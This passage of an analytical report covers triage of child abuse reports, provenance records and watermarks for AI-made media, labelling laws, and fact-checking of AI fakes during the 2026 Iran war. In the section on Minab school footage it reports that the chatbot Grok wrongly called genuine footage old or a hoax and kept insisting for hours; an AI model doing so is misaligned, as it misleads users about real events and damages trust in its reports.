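When more files arrive than the team can clear, the whole shortfall falls on the low-priority files. If 90 of the 110 daily arrivals are high-priority, the team has time for only 10 of the 20 low-priority files. After a year of this, a new low-priority file would wait about 230 working days, ten times as long as it would without ranking. If 100 or more high-priority files arrive each day, the team will in effect never reach the low-priority ones.

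An urgent file that the software wrongly ranks low has to wait with the low-priority files. Suppose the software gives high priority to 95% of urgent files. In the example with 99 arrivals, the average delay for all urgent files falls from one day to about 0.12 day, but the other 5% wait two days, twice as long as they would have without the software. An overloaded team might never open them, and its reported delay could still look excellent because statistics based on completed reviews would leave them out.

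Ranking can still be worthwhile, because a busy team also has the most to gain from it. For a clinic with one radiologist who takes ten minutes per scan, Thompson and colleagues report that the software saves a patient with the disease about two minutes when the clinic is at 30% of capacity and about an hour at 80%. Their formula gives closer to 3 and 36 minutes, since the average wait at 80% would be only 40 minutes without the software. In both sets of figures, the time saved grows steeply with the load.

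Triage software can delay patients with a condition it doesn't look for. Mastrianni, Deshpande and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantitative Framework to Predict Wait-Time Impacts Due to AI-Triage Devices*, simulated a clinic in which software looked for blocked brain arteries while other patients had bleeding around the brain. With the clinic at 80% of capacity, setting the software to flag more scans at first helped patients with blocked arteries, but the benefit peaked when it wrongly flagged about 20% of scans without a blockage. Beyond that point, false alarms filled the front of the queue, and the delay for patients with bleeding grew from less than 15 minutes to about 50.

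These results come from a model, but the same could happen in child protection. A tool that ranks files by the severity of the visible abuse would delay a mild-looking picture taken by someone who lives with the child. If it marked too many files as urgent, it would also be much less useful for the severe cases. Mastrianni and colleagues found that in a very congested clinic, interrupting a radiologist in the middle of another scan saved almost no extra time. An overloaded team could therefore keep its ranking simple by letting analysts finish the file they are working on.

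A team could limit the harm from wrong rankings by reserving a few reviews a day for low-priority files picked at random. Five a day would come to 1,150 a year. If 2.1% of those files were real, as in the earlier example, the team would find about 24. Most of the wrongly ranked files would remain in the backlog, but the team would learn roughly how many there were and what the software tended to get wrong.

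### Tools that label and group reports

Many organisations have built tools to help officers rank reports, but few have published results.

The CyberTipline form contains several fields that can guide triage. *Putting the Count Back Into Accountability* lists a flag for high-priority reports and labels for spam, live streaming, viral content, blackmail over sexual images and pictures that children may have taken of themselves. Companies can also classify an image by the child's stage of development and the type of content. These fields take little effort to use, but they help only if companies fill them in correctly.

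NCMEC's labels and hash matching reduce repeated viewing, since most of the files companies submit are repeats. NCMEC says the process helps urgent reports get immediate attention, but it gives no figure for how much sooner police reach a child as a result.

Police receive the reports through NCMEC's Case Management Tool, which lets them sort and filter their queue and alerts them to high-priority reports. The FBI, all the ICAC task forces and police in other countries have access to the tool, which is available in eight languages. NCMEC publishes no comparison of how quickly or accurately police work with and without it.

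Grouping related reports can save time without requiring anyone to judge which child matters most. *Using the NCMEC Hash Value List*, by Jared Barnhart of Cellebrite, which sells forensic software, describes one method called bundling, which combines many reports of the same viral image into a single tip. In early 2025, NCMEC told the US Congress that bundling had contributed to the fall in reports in 2024, according to Global Platform for Child Exploitation Policy's *2024 CyberTipline data highlights*. But NCMEC also named Meta's adoption of end-to-end encryption as a cause, so the fall doesn't show how much work bundling saved. If officers had been closing these reports within minutes, bundling might save less time than the number of reports removed suggests.

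Linking different reports about the same offender is harder than bundling, and Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *How to Fix the Online Child Exploitation Reporting System* describes progress as slow. But linking could also be more valuable, because several weak reports about one person may together justify an investigation.

Dutch police helped develop AviaTor, an EU-funded tool that puts the most important details of each report on one screen. Jaap van Oss, who led the national child exploitation team, said in INHOPE's interview *Combatting Cybercrime using AviaTor* (about 2020) that police might receive the same material hundreds of times, and that his team had to search thousands of reports for the few hundred that needed immediate action. He said the tool made important details visible at once, but he was part of the project and gave no measurements.

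Accounts of two larger projects also describe their aims more than their results. The EU-funded GRACE project built a platform that ranks cases and cross-matches referrals, according to CORDIS's *Enhancing law enforcement's ability to fight online child sexual abuse*. NCMEC is spending $10 million over three years on new CyberTipline technology, which it expects to shorten processing times and identify urgent cases sooner, according to its *Modernizing the CyberTipline*.

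### Software that ranks new material

Hash matching can't recognise new files, so developers have trained classifiers to estimate from a file's contents or name whether it shows abuse. *Artificial intelligence and child sexual abuse* (Wolbers, Cubitt and Cahill, 2025) reviews 33 studies, published up to March 2024, of AI tools for detecting or investigating such abuse. Researchers tried to evaluate the tool in 28 of the studies, but only seven included a test in real or nearly real conditions. Wolbers and colleagues couldn't compare the tools' effectiveness because the studies' measures and data differed too much.

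One of the seven concerned iCOP, a toolkit that searches peer-to-peer networks for new abuse material by analysing filenames, images and audio. It was quite accurate on data from real cases when it combined filenames with images. This is good evidence that software can find likely abuse material in a large collection, but not that it can identify which child police should look for first or whether the child exists.

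Tools closer to triage had weaker results. One team tried to sort abuse images by severity, and another used a language model to assess written hotline reports. Wolbers and colleagues report that both had limited efficacy.

Only one of the three tested tools that help investigators after detection had strong results. It matched the faces and voices of victims and offenders across genuine abuse videos, with a true match rate of 93.8% to 98.8% and a false match rate of 1% to 5%. Such a tool could show that a new video belongs to a series police already know. But if the 1% rate applied to every comparison, checking one face against 40,000 unidentified series would produce about 400 false matches. If a face has been swapped, even a correct match may lead police to the wrong child.

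*CaseLinker* (2026) describes a newer, open-source system that gives each case a priority score. In a test on 47 cases, it ranked five as high priority, 23 as medium and 19 as low. Its developers checked the five high-priority cases by hand and confirmed that all involved infants, several victims or signs of severe abuse. But the score is based largely on severity and the number of victims, so this check mainly confirms that the software applied its rules correctly. A better test would look for children in danger among the 19 low-priority cases. The system ranked all 47 in under a tenth of a millisecond, but that speed is little help to a team whose delays come from investigating cases.

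### Ranking suspects instead of images

The tool with the strongest published results, the Kent Internet Risk Assessment Tool (KIRAT), ranks people. British police developed it to identify which suspects with abuse images were most likely to have abused children themselves. Its 17 factors include previous convictions and access to children. These factors can be informative even when nobody can tell whether a suspect's images are synthetic.

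*KIRAT* (Long, Alison and colleagues, 2016) tested the tool's second version on police files about 374 convicted offenders, 170 of whom had also been convicted or accused of sexual offences against a child in person. The tool placed 97.6% of those 170 in its two higher risk levels and 62.3% of the other 204 in its two lower levels. It missed about four of the more dangerous offenders and ranked about 77 of the others high. In total, it put roughly 243 of the 374, or 65%, near the front of the queue. Police using it would miss few dangerous suspects but save less time than the 97.6% figure might suggest.

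The base rate matters here too. If only 10% of suspects had abused a child in person, about 22% of those ranked high and 0.4% of those ranked low would be abusers. Police would then have good reason to investigate low-ranked suspects later, but still couldn't assume they were harmless.

The results may also overstate the tool's accuracy. Long and colleagues seem to have selected the 17 factors from 166 candidates using the same files they tested it on. They also used previous convictions both to help define the dangerous group and to predict who belonged to it. Rhodes (2023), in *An Evidence-based Approach to Prioritising Indecent Images of Children Offenders*, addressed part of this problem by testing a version for international use on 1,148 offenders in 12 countries. The model remained statistically significant without the two items on past convictions and allegations of contact offences,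 so the other factors have some predictive value.

Rhodes found that online training didn't make officers more accurate at identifying the risk factors, though they were already good at it and many had used KIRAT before. Rhodes lists reduced victimisation among the tool's effects but leaves calculating its costs and benefits to future research. The offenders in Long and colleagues' study were convicted between 2001 and 2013, so the study's accuracy figures may not hold for people who make AI images.

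Australian police have a tool for ranking CyberTipline reports. Mount, Mazerolle and colleagues developed it in *Triaging online child abuse material* (2021) after finding the previous tool unfit for the purpose. Only six of the old tool's questions were significantly associated with police taking action, including questions about an immediate threat to a child, the content of images and chats, and whether police were likely to solve the case. The new tool was quicker to complete, and its ratings agreed with the old tool's in 93.6% of a sample of cases from 2018.

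Saving effort is useful, but agreement with an unfit tool is weak evidence of accuracy. Police action is also an imperfect standard, because officers are more likely to act on reports they consider important. If they tend to overlook a certain kind of case, a tool that predicts their actions will rank it low too.

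## Do provenance records and labels settle the question?

Detectors estimate a file's origin from its contents, and they are often wrong. Investigators would need them much less if every camera and AI tool attached a reliable record of how it made each file. The technology for such provenance records exists, and the EU and California now require AI companies to mark what their tools produce. The records are most useful for pictures from authenticated cameras and mainstream AI tools, and least useful for abuse material, much of which offenders make privately with openly available AI models.

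### How a signed record works

The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), whose steering committee includes Google, Meta and Microsoft, publishes the main standard for provenance records. The public sees these records under the name Content Credentials.

Suppose a photographer uses a camera that supports the standard. The camera writes statements about each picture, such as the time and the device used, and computes a hash of the image. It signs the statements and the hash with its private key, a secret code, and embeds the signed record in the file. If the photographer crops the picture in a program that supports the standard, the program adds the crop to the record and signs the new version. An AI image generator can attach the same kind of record, with a statement that the picture is AI-generated.

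Anyone with suitable software can check the file. The software recomputes the hash, compares it with the signed one, and confirms the signature using the public key that matches the camera's private key. Even a small change to the picture or the record breaks the match. The software also checks whether the signer is on C2PA's trusted list. C2PA says a product must pass a security evaluation to get a signing certificate.

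C2PA's *Content Credentials Deployment Guidance* (2026) describes three results that a check can produce.

| Result | What it shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted | Nobody has changed the file or its record since signing, and the signer is on C2PA's list | Whether the scene is what it appears to be |
| Valid | Nobody has changed the file or its record since signing | Whether the signer is reliable |
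| No Content Credentials found | The file has no embedded record | Whether it ever had one, and whether AI made the file |

A trusted record is strong evidence of where a file came from, but C2PA warns that it can't establish whether the content is true. For example, a camera can sign a photograph of a staged scene. An AI tool can also sign an altered photograph of a real child, so a file with "AI" in its record may still show a child whom investigators need to find.

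The core standard identifies the product that made a file, but not the person who used it. Police can still use a record that names an AI company and a time, because it shows them which company to ask about the user.

C2PA's advice about missing records isn't entirely consistent. Its explainer tells readers to assume nothing about a file's trustworthiness just because it has no record, while its deployment guidance recommends treating such files "cautiously". Caution makes sense for an editor deciding whether to publish a picture, but a missing record gives an analyst looking for victims no reason to doubt that the child is real, since most old abuse photographs predate the standard.

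An analyst can learn little from a missing provenance record. Suppose half the files in a queue are synthetic, 5% of the synthetic files arrive with a record that identifies them as AI-made, and none of the real files has such a record. A file without one is then 48.7% likely to be synthetic, compared with 50% before the analyst checked. If 95% of synthetic files arrived with a record, the figure would fall to 4.8%. A missing record would be good evidence of a real photograph only if nearly every AI tool attached one and nearly every copy kept it.

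### Watermarks and fingerprints

People often remove the provenance record by accident. A screenshot contains only the picture, and many programs discard the record when they save a new copy. A watermark is harder to lose because it is part of the picture. Google's SynthID, for example, adds a signal that people can't see but Google's software can detect.

A watermark can hold only a little information, so it can't replace a full editing history. Finding a watermark supports the claim that a particular company's tool made or altered the file. C2PA cautions that people can sometimes remove or forge a watermark, so neither finding one nor failing to find one is conclusive. A file with no SynthID signal may also come from one of the many AI tools that don't use SynthID.

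In a third method, fingerprinting, the company computes a value from the picture's contents and stores it with the provenance record, without adding anything to the file. If someone later finds a copy without the record, software can compute the value again and search for the original. This resembles the visual matching that NCMEC uses to find near-copies of abuse images, and it can produce false matches in the same way. C2PA recommends combining all three methods, so that a watermark or fingerprint can lead back to a record that the file has lost.

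Tools that look for a watermark tend to work best on content made by the same company's AI. In a small test by NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sources, Google's Gemini chatbot recognised all five Google-made images with their visible watermarks removed. It did much worse with videos from Sora, OpenAI's video generator. An investigator with an unfamiliar file may therefore have to try several companies' tools. Since police shouldn't upload abuse images to public websites, they would also need versions that run on their own secure systems.

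### Cameras, AI companies and platforms

C2PA began certifying products in June 2025. By 14 May 2026, 54 products from 31 companies had passed, and more than 120 other companies had expressed interest. These totals include software as well as devices, so they don't show how many people have a camera or phone that signs its pictures. Some companies use the standard without certification, but C2PA warns that their records may not work with everyone else's software.

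Camera makers such as Sony and Nikon belong to C2PA. In 2024, YouTube introduced a "Captured with a camera" label for videos with an intact provenance record from a supporting device. At the time, creators had to follow a careful workflow to keep that record intact through editing, according to PetaPixel's *YouTube’s New Content Credentials Point Toward a More Transparent Future* (2024). A professional photographer might do this, but most people filming on a phone probably won't.

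AI companies also differ in how they label their tools' output. According to the technology site AI Productivity, OpenAI announced in May 2026 that it was extending its use of Content Credentials, adopting SynthID watermarks and releasing a public verification tool. In March 2026, Meta did not seem to be attaching Content Credentials to pictures from its meta.ai tool, although it helps run C2PA.

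A file that carries a provenance record can lose it when someone posts the file online. For The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025), reporters made a video with Sora, confirmed that it had Content Credentials and posted it on eight platforms. All eight removed the credentials. Only YouTube told viewers that the clip was "Altered or synthetic content", and they had to open the video's description to see it.

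Indicator, a publication that investigates digital deception, ran a larger test the same month. It published 516 posts containing AI images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube, and the platforms correctly labelled 169 of them, or 33%. Pinterest did best, labelling 55%. Google and Meta often failed to label content from their own AI tools, and TikTok labelled only videos made with its own tools.

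Indicator repeated the test in March 2026 with more than 200 images and videos from Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. LinkedIn and Pinterest labelled 67% of the content posted to them, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third, while Instagram labelled only 15 of 105 images, or 14%. Every platform except Instagram had improved, according to Indicator's *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress*. Whether a post was labelled depended on the AI tool, the upload device and the platform. IPTC's *AI disclosure on social media* notes that LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube labelled everything that came from OpenAI's models.

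These tests were fairly easy because the files came from well-known companies and all five platforms had promised to label AI content. The research group AI Forensics instead studied what users found when they searched. About half of the posts with synthetic images on TikTok had a label, as did 23% of those on Instagram, though the Instagram figure comes from only 13 posts.

A public label warns someone scrolling through a feed, but police who later receive a copy of the file need an intact provenance record. Andy Parsons of Adobe, one of the people behind C2PA, told Indicator that many platforms read provenance data and sometimes use it internally without showing it to users. A platform may therefore have information about a file's origin that is missing from the copy its users download.

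### What the new laws require

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of generative AI to mark its output in a machine-readable form. This has applied since 2 August 2026 to systems that came onto the market on or after that date. Older systems had until 2 December, according to Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026). *EU Finalises Transparency Rules for AI-Generated Content*, a guide by the law firm Paul, Weiss, gives a further deadline of 2 February 2027 for making watermark detection work across different systems.

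Article 50 also requires people and organisations that use AI to create deepfakes to disclose that the content is artificial, with some exceptions. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, according to Faegre Drinker's *EU AI Act Commission Confirms Transparency Code of Practice as Adequate*. A voluntary code of practice asks AI companies to mark their output in more than one way, which would help when a file loses its record. But Cobalt's *Digital Omnibus on AI* notes that nobody has to mark content already circulating before 2 August, so a large stock of unmarked AI images will remain.

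California's AI Transparency Act took effect on the same day as Article 50, and the state amended it on 30 September. The act originally covered AI systems with more than one million monthly users. The first amendment to the law, whose text appears in CalMatters' *SB 1000* (2026), removed that threshold with immediate effect. The act now covers anyone who produces a generative AI system that the public can use in California.

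These companies must embed a hidden disclosure in images, video and audio, as far as technically feasible. The disclosure must identify the company, the system and its version, the time, and whether the system created or altered the content. It must also include a unique identifier and be "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove". Companies no longer have to offer users a visible label, but they must provide a free tool for checking the hidden one. Mayer Brown (2025) gives the penalty as $5,000 per violation, with each day counting as a separate violation.

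From 1 January 2027, the second amendment requires social networks, file-sharing sites, search engines and mass messaging services with more than two million monthly users to look for provenance data in the content they distribute. They must show users whether the data identifies a file as AI-made or captured by a camera, and let them inspect the details. According to GovBuddy's *AB 2713* (2026), they also must not knowingly strip the data from files, as far as is technically feasible. All eight platforms in The Washington Post's test removed such data.

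Cameras and phones are the last devices to be covered. The California Legislature's *California AI Transparency Act* (2025) requires those first produced for sale in California from 1 January 2028 to offer users a hidden disclosure of their own. People keep phones and cameras for years, so unsigned photographs will remain common well after that date.

Early compliance was poor. In August 2026, Indicator and the human rights organisation WITNESS looked for checking tools from 13 AI companies large enough to fall under California's original rules. Seven did not appear to have a public tool. Of the other six, only one had a tool that recognised all the test images made by its own AI, according to Indicator's *AI generators are now required to offer detection tools*. The laws had only just taken effect, and the EU's deadline for existing systems was still four months away, so a later test could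 find better results.

### Why abuse material benefits least

Compliance by large AI companies such as OpenAI and Google would do little about offenders who run a model on their own computers. Anyone can download an openly available model and produce pictures without a company's involvement. The IWF has found offenders sharing models that generate images of particular victims, and someone who makes or uses one has no reason to attach a record of what they did.

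California's rules reach a little further because the state removed the user threshold, bringing small websites within the law, which could include "nudify" services. Websites that let people download AI models also face new duties from January 2027, according to TechInformed's *California AI Transparency Act becomes operative*. But these rules can't add a watermark to models that people have already downloaded, and a service that profits from sexual images of children is unlikely to label them carefully. A ban makes more sense than a labelling rule for AI systems designed to generate CSAM. The EU has banned such systems, with a grace period that ended on 2 December 2026, according to the Luxembourg business federation FEDIL.

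An intact camera record could show that an abuse photograph came from a real device at a particular time. It would be most useful for preventing the most dangerous error, which is dismissing a genuine photograph as synthetic. But an abuser who wants to stay anonymous has a reason to remove the record before sharing the file. Police are more likely to find these records on seized devices, where the original files may still be intact.

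Photographers and news agencies, by contrast, want others to be able to trace their pictures. If an agency signs everything it publishes, an editor can confirm that a picture came from the agency and that nobody has altered it since. Mainstream AI companies also have legal and commercial reasons to mark their output. Provenance records therefore work best when the person who makes a file wants to be honest about its origin, or at least uses a tool from a company that marks its output.

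### Labels on reports to NCMEC

When a platform reports an abuse image, it can tell NCMEC whether it believes the image is AI-generated, but platforms seldom do. From 2023 to 2025, NCMEC's staff categorised 158,000 files as AI-generated, about 14 for every one that companies marked.

The form had no option for flagging individual files until late 2023. That explains little of the gap, because few AI-related reports arrived that year. The 158,000 files may include repeat copies, and some of NCMEC's labels may be wrong, but the gap is large enough to suggest that most companies weren't routinely checking. NCMEC calls the labels "critical" to how police triage and investigate reports.

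Grossman and Pfefferkorn looked into the reasons in a 2025 Stanford study, interviewing 52 people, including platform staff, police, educators, legislators and victims. Platforms were reporting the CSAM they found without systematically trying to determine whether it was AI-generated, which left that task to NCMEC and police, according to the Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *New Report on AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material*.

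Platform staff generally told the researchers they could recognise AI CSAM, so lack of ability doesn't seem to be the main reason. Most said the material they saw still had obvious signs of being synthetic. They may have been too confident, because moderators who mistake a convincing AI image for a photograph usually don't find out. They also believed AI CSAM was still rare on their platforms, but they may have undercounted it for the same reason.

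In Techdirt's *Another Look At The STOP CSAM Act*, Pfefferkorn gives several reasons why platforms leave the AI-generated label off their reports. The law requires them to report the image whether or not it is AI-generated, and most fields on the form are optional. A moderator who has already removed the file gains nothing by studying it while the queue grows. Many reports also go out automatically after a hash match, without anyone at the platform looking at the image.

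Closer inspection would also harm moderators. Interviewees said AI CSAM tended to be more violent or extreme than other material, and one called it "nightmarescape" content. One company that did label its reports still relied on people to make the judgement. An employee of another platform said it was extremely difficult, even with a lot of effort, to tell whether an AI image was wholly synthetic or based on a real child.

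Platforms also worry about labelling a genuine photograph as AI-generated. If police then put the report aside, the child's family might sue the company, and the moderator who applied the label would have to live with the mistake. Nobody is likely to blame a platform for an unlabelled AI image, so leaving the box empty is safer for the company.

Grossman and Pfefferkorn urged platforms to invest in checking newly discovered CSAM and to label it accurately. They also recommended that each platform tell NCMEC its policy on checking and labelling, which would take little effort and make existing reports more useful. NCMEC could then tell whether an empty box means that someone at a company that checks every new file thought the image was real, or only that the company never checks.

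### The dispute over compulsory labels

The 2025 version of the STOP CSAM Act, a US bill, would require companies to indicate in each report whether an image was AI-made or altered, if that information was "reasonably available" to them. A Senate committee had approved the bill by that August. A company that knowingly left the information out, or knowingly gave false information, could face a civil penalty of $50,000 to $250,000.

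The best argument for mandatory labelling is that companies mark few files voluntarily. This leaves most of the labelling to NCMEC, and a penalty would give companies a reason to do more of it. Companies may also have evidence that NCMEC lacks, such as the original upload or, if they run an AI tool, the user's prompt. Pfefferkorn accepts that a mandate could make labels more consistent and accurate.

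But Pfefferkorn argues that the bill's wording is much too broad. It covers any image "created in whole or in part through the use of software", including a real photograph that someone has merely brightened or flipped. A ticked box could then mean either a real photograph, converted to black and white, of a child who is being abused now, or an image of a child who doesn't exist. Police would have to search for only the first child, so the label would be worse than useless for triage. The ambiguous "Generative AI" checkbox already causes a similar problem.

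The bill's penalties apply only to companies that act knowingly, but Pfefferkorn also fears that it would punish honest mistakes. A company might have to go through a costly investigation to prove that a mistake was honest, and it is unclear how much checking would be enough. Companies could respond by ticking the box more often and adding a disclaimer that the label is only a guess. Small platforms, which may send a handful of reports a year and have no detection software, would find it especially hard to comply.

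The burden on moderators is a strong objection to making them study every image. Congress could avoid that burden by instead requiring companies to pass on evidence they already have, such as a provenance record, a watermark result or the prompt that produced the picture. Software can collect these without moderators spending longer on the image. California will require large platforms to look for provenance data from January 2027, so including it in a report should take little extra work.

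The form would also need separate options for a wholly generated image, an altered photograph, a minor edit and a file that nobody had checked. Moderators could then record their uncertainty, and police would know whether a label came from a signed record or someone's impression. Such a rule would still miss most images from privately run models because they arrive without a record or a prompt, so NCMEC's analysts would have to keep judging those themselves.

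## How do moderators and fact-checkers cope with synthetic media?

News footage also tends to reach fact-checkers without a provenance record, so they have to work out where it came from. In one way they are better placed than investigators of abuse images, because events such as missile strikes happen in public. They can compare a video of a strike with satellite pictures, other people's videos and witness accounts, and can ask strangers online for help. But a false clip may reach millions of people before anyone has finished checking it. Copeland's *AI-generated Iran war videos surge* quotes an expert who told BBC Verify, the BBC's fact-checking team, that AI tools can now do "in minutes" what used to require professional video production.

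### Checking one video

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, a strike hit a primary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran. Iranian authorities said it killed 168 people. A video soon appeared of a crowd outside a smoking, partly collapsed building. In New Lines Magazine's *Investigation Debunks Claims IRGC Bombed Iranian School* (2026), a reporter describes checking the video.

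The reporter first searched for the earliest copy by running screenshots from several points in the video through Google, Bing and Yandex. The searches found nothing from before 28 February. An older copy would have proved that the video showed a different event. Finding none is weaker evidence, because search engines miss a great deal and a newly generated fake has no older copy either.

The reporter then had to locate the school. A source had said it stood beside a navy base on Resalat Boulevard, so the reporter spent about 30 minutes searching online maps and satellite pictures of that street for a building with the right outline and surrounding trees. Meanwhile, somebody on Telegram had matched the trees, building and kerb pattern to a satellite image, which sped up the work considerably. The reporter and two other investigators arrived at the same coordinates. The magazine describes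 their results as independent, though the reporter had seen the Telegram match before finishing.

Knowing the place and season can also expose a false picture. Some accounts blamed the strike on a failed Iranian missile and posted a photo of the supposed launch. It showed snowcapped mountains, which nobody could see from Minab, and another investigator traced the photo to Zanjan, roughly 800 miles away.

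The half hour on the maps covered only one step, and the reporter already knew the street and had help. Someone with a clip of an unnamed street could easily need several hours. Fact-checkers seldom publish such timings, so it is hard to say how long this typically takes.

A forensic test can be much quicker if the file has a watermark. When Iran's embassy in Austria published a picture of a blood-spattered schoolbag, the Spanish public broadcaster RTVE used Google's SynthID tool to establish that Google's AI had made the picture. *AI on the frontlines*, an article from the EBU, the alliance of European public broadcasters, describes this check and several others from the first days of the war.

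Files without a watermark are harder to check. Since March 2023, WITNESS has run the Deepfakes Rapid Response Force, which connects journalists and fact-checkers with forensic specialists. WITNESS found that in 36% of the force's cases, some of the most advanced detection tools gave no reliable result, for reasons including heavy compression. People probably send the force mainly what they can't resolve themselves, so the tools should fail less often on ordinary clips.

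Most fact-checks don't depend on AI detectors. ImageWhisperer's *Monthly Fact Check Intelligence Report* (2026) covers 943 claims that fact-checkers examined in March 2026 and sorts them by the main method used. Checking the source settled 465 claims, AI detection tools 145, reverse image searches 125 and visible mistakes in the picture 94. Even if all 145 claims settled by detection tools were among the 313 that involved AI, the tools would have settled fewer than half of those.

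### Footage from the Iran war

The New York Times identified more than 110 different AI-generated images and videos about the war in its first two weeks, according to The Decoder's *AI-generated war footage is going viral*. That count, about eight a day, includes only those the newspaper found. ABC 17 News reported that fakes experts had identified drew tens of millions of views in nearly two weeks, while BBC Verify counted hundreds of millions for the examples it analysed. The two totals cover different clips, and neither measures how many viewers believed what they saw.

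Some fakes depicted real events. Supporters of the Iranian government shared a picture of a wrecked American radar in Qatar. Satellite images confirmed that Iran had hit and damaged the radar, but *A War of Narratives Powered by AI*, by the Iranian fact-checkers Factnameh, showed that the picture was AI-generated. It had a solid octagonal antenna standing on the ground, while the real one has circular panels and sits on top of a large building. The British fact-checkers Full Fact dealt with a similar case when an MP shared an image of parents burying children from the Minab school. The image was fake, although the strike had taken place.

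An event may have happened even if a picture of it is fake, just as the abuse in a video may be real even if a face in it is false. But readers who see only the "fake" verdict may start to doubt the event too.

People also doubted genuine footage of the school. Social media users accused RTVE and other broadcasters of publishing a fake, and some asked Grok, the social network X's chatbot, to check. Grok wrongly dated the image to a 2021 attack in Kabul. RTVE's fact-checkers complained that "for hours, Grok insisted on its mistake", even calling the media reports a hoax. The German broadcaster DW found that Grok had also linked footage from Minab to a 2014 attack on a school in Pakistan, although the video from that attack looks entirely different.

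These reports show that an automatic answer can arrive long before a careful one and still be wrong hours later. A user who trusted Grok would have dismissed real footage of a strike on a school. The reports don't describe any newsroom that withheld the footage because of the doubts.

Professional suppliers were not always reliable either. Baig and Kietzmann (2026), in *How fake images from Iran misled media outlets*, describe how AI-generated pictures from a photo agency, SalamPix, got past several newsrooms, including their own at DW. Editors who trust an agency save the time a full check would take, but this works only if the agency has checked the images itself.

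About a third of the cases the Rapid Response Force has analysed involved authentic media that someone had wrongly labelled as AI-generated, according to WITNESS. These are disputed files, so the share among all news footage must be far lower. Still, editors and detectives have good reason to treat a claim that a picture is AI-made as weak evidence that it is.

### How many false claims involve AI?

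The European Digital Media Observatory (EDMO), an EU-funded network, asks its member organisations each month how many of their fact-checks dealt with content made or altered with AI. The table combines figures from NewsMeter's *OSINT Pulse* (2025) for October, EDMO (2026) for December, EDMO's *Monthly brief no. 58* (2026) for March and EDMO's *Monthly Report no. 1* (2026) for June.

| Month | Fact-checks published | About AI content | Share |
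|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 1,722 | 210 | 12% |
| December 2025 | 1,605 | 252 | 16% |
| March 2026 | 1,690 | 338 | 20% |
| June 2026 | 1,361 | 210 | 15% |

The March share matched the record set in January, before the war began. It fell to about 11% in May and rose again in June, probably because of a craze for AI-generated videos of supposed football fans at the World Cup. The members published the same number of AI fact-checks in June as in October, and the share was higher in June only because they published fewer fact-checks on everything else.

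Even in the first full month of a war in which both sides' supporters used AI heavily, four out of five European fact-checks were about something else. These figures count articles, so a popular fake may be counted several times if several organisations check it. They also reflect what fact-checkers chose to examine, which may differ from what people saw.

ImageWhisperer's sample for the same month had a higher AI share, 33%. It merged articles about the same claim, favoured English-language material and relied on searches for words such as "deepfake", which would tend to turn up more AI cases. Google's Gemini model sorted the claims and may have misclassified some. Old pictures and videos in a new context made up 22% of the sample and other media out of context 13%, together slightly more than the AI cases.

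The share was higher still in *AI is Shaping The Online Narrative Around the War*, ASL19's list of false claims from Persian-language social media. Of the 25 claims described, 14 involved AI-made or AI-altered pictures or video. But the researchers chose the claims as examples of recurring themes, so the list can't show how common AI fakes were.

AI fakes may take up more of fact-checkers' time than their share suggests. If a clip reuses old footage, a search can turn up the original and settle the question. One video in ASL19's list showed an explosion at a checkpoint in Tehran, but the fact-checkers had the earlier footage, in which nothing explodes. A wholly generated clip has no original, so fact-checkers have to look for mistakes such as unreadable signs, cars that vanish or a flag attached to nothing. AI developers are steadily getting rid of such mistakes.

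### The people who do the checking

Most fact-checking organisations are small. The International Fact-Checking Network (IFCN) surveyed 141 organisations for its *State of the Fact-Checkers Report* (2026) and found that 61.7% had ten or fewer full-time employees. In 2025, 38.3% cut full-time staff and only 23.4% added any. Almost half (49.6%) called deepfakes and other synthetic media a major challenge to their work, and another 42.3% called them a moderate one.

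Fact-checkers worried more about money, and 89.1% named funding when the survey asked for their biggest challenges. In January 2025 Meta announced that it would stop paying outside organisations to check posts in the United States and would rely on notes written by users instead. The programme continues elsewhere, but many fact-checkers fear that Meta will close it there too. Nearly 160 projects belonged to it in early 2025, about a third of the world's active fact-checking projects, according to Reporters' Lab's *Fact-checkers persevere as politicians, platforms turn up heat* (2025). Of the 85 organisations that told IFCN how much they depended on the programme, 37.7% got more than half of their 2025 revenue from it.

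Few fact-checkers expect software to make up for lost staff. Just over half have built AI tools into their work, mostly for research and translation, but the share who expect AI to take the lead within three years fell from 12.9% to 5.8%, and 44.5% complained of a lack of reliable tools.

The work is also distressing. The reporter who checked the Minab video wrote of having to "compartmentalize" scenes such as a small hand in the rubble. The method of checking may affect how much distressing detail a person has to look at. Investigators can locate a video by studying trees and kerbs, but they may have to examine faces and bodies repeatedly to find signs of AI. Moderators and police who judge abuse images usually can't avoid such close examination, because an unknown room is much harder to locate than a street.

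Fact-checkers also face hostility. In IFCN's survey, 65% of organisations reported harassment or threats in 2025, down from 78% the year before, though about a quarter said the attacks had become more frequent.

### Notes written by users

X has long relied on the kind of system Meta is adopting. Any participant in its Community Notes programme can write a note adding context to a post, and other participants rate it. X displays the note only if enough people who usually disagree find it helpful. This makes it hard for one political camp to push through a misleading note, but it also keeps most notes from appearing.

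*Generative AI as a weapon of war in Iran*, an analysis of X's public data by the think tank Brookings, found more than 5,000 notes mentioning AI in the weeks after the war began. For two months, such notes had made up 7% to 8% of all notes, compared with 1.5% around the 2024 US election. The search terms included "bot" and the names of chatbots, so some of these notes were probably about fake accounts. Others may have wrongly called a genuine video AI-generated. The increase is therefore more certain than the exact percentages.

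As the number of notes about AI grew, participants rated a smaller share of all notes helpful. Brookings doesn't measure how long notes took to appear, but it explains why such a system struggles in a crisis. A company with its own moderators can move them to the most urgent work, whereas X can't control how many volunteers turn up on a given day or whether they agree. Many volunteers also lack specialist tools, or the experience to recognize when those tools are unreliable. During the war, some amateur investigators used supposed AI detectors to dismiss authentic images.

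The shortage of visible notes also weakens enforcement of another X rule. Users who post AI videos of armed conflict without saying so can lose their share of advertising revenue for 90 days. X relies on two things to catch them: the file's metadata, which people can remove, and notes that have passed the vote.

A comparison by the Spanish fact-checkers Maldita.es (2026) suggests that professional checks reach more posts than Community Notes do. They looked at viral disinformation related to Ukraine, much of it AI-generated. On Facebook, most of the posts had labels from independent fact-checkers. On X, only one had a Community Note, and Telegram showed no warnings. Maldita.es has an interest in the result and looked at only one set of stories, but the difference is large.

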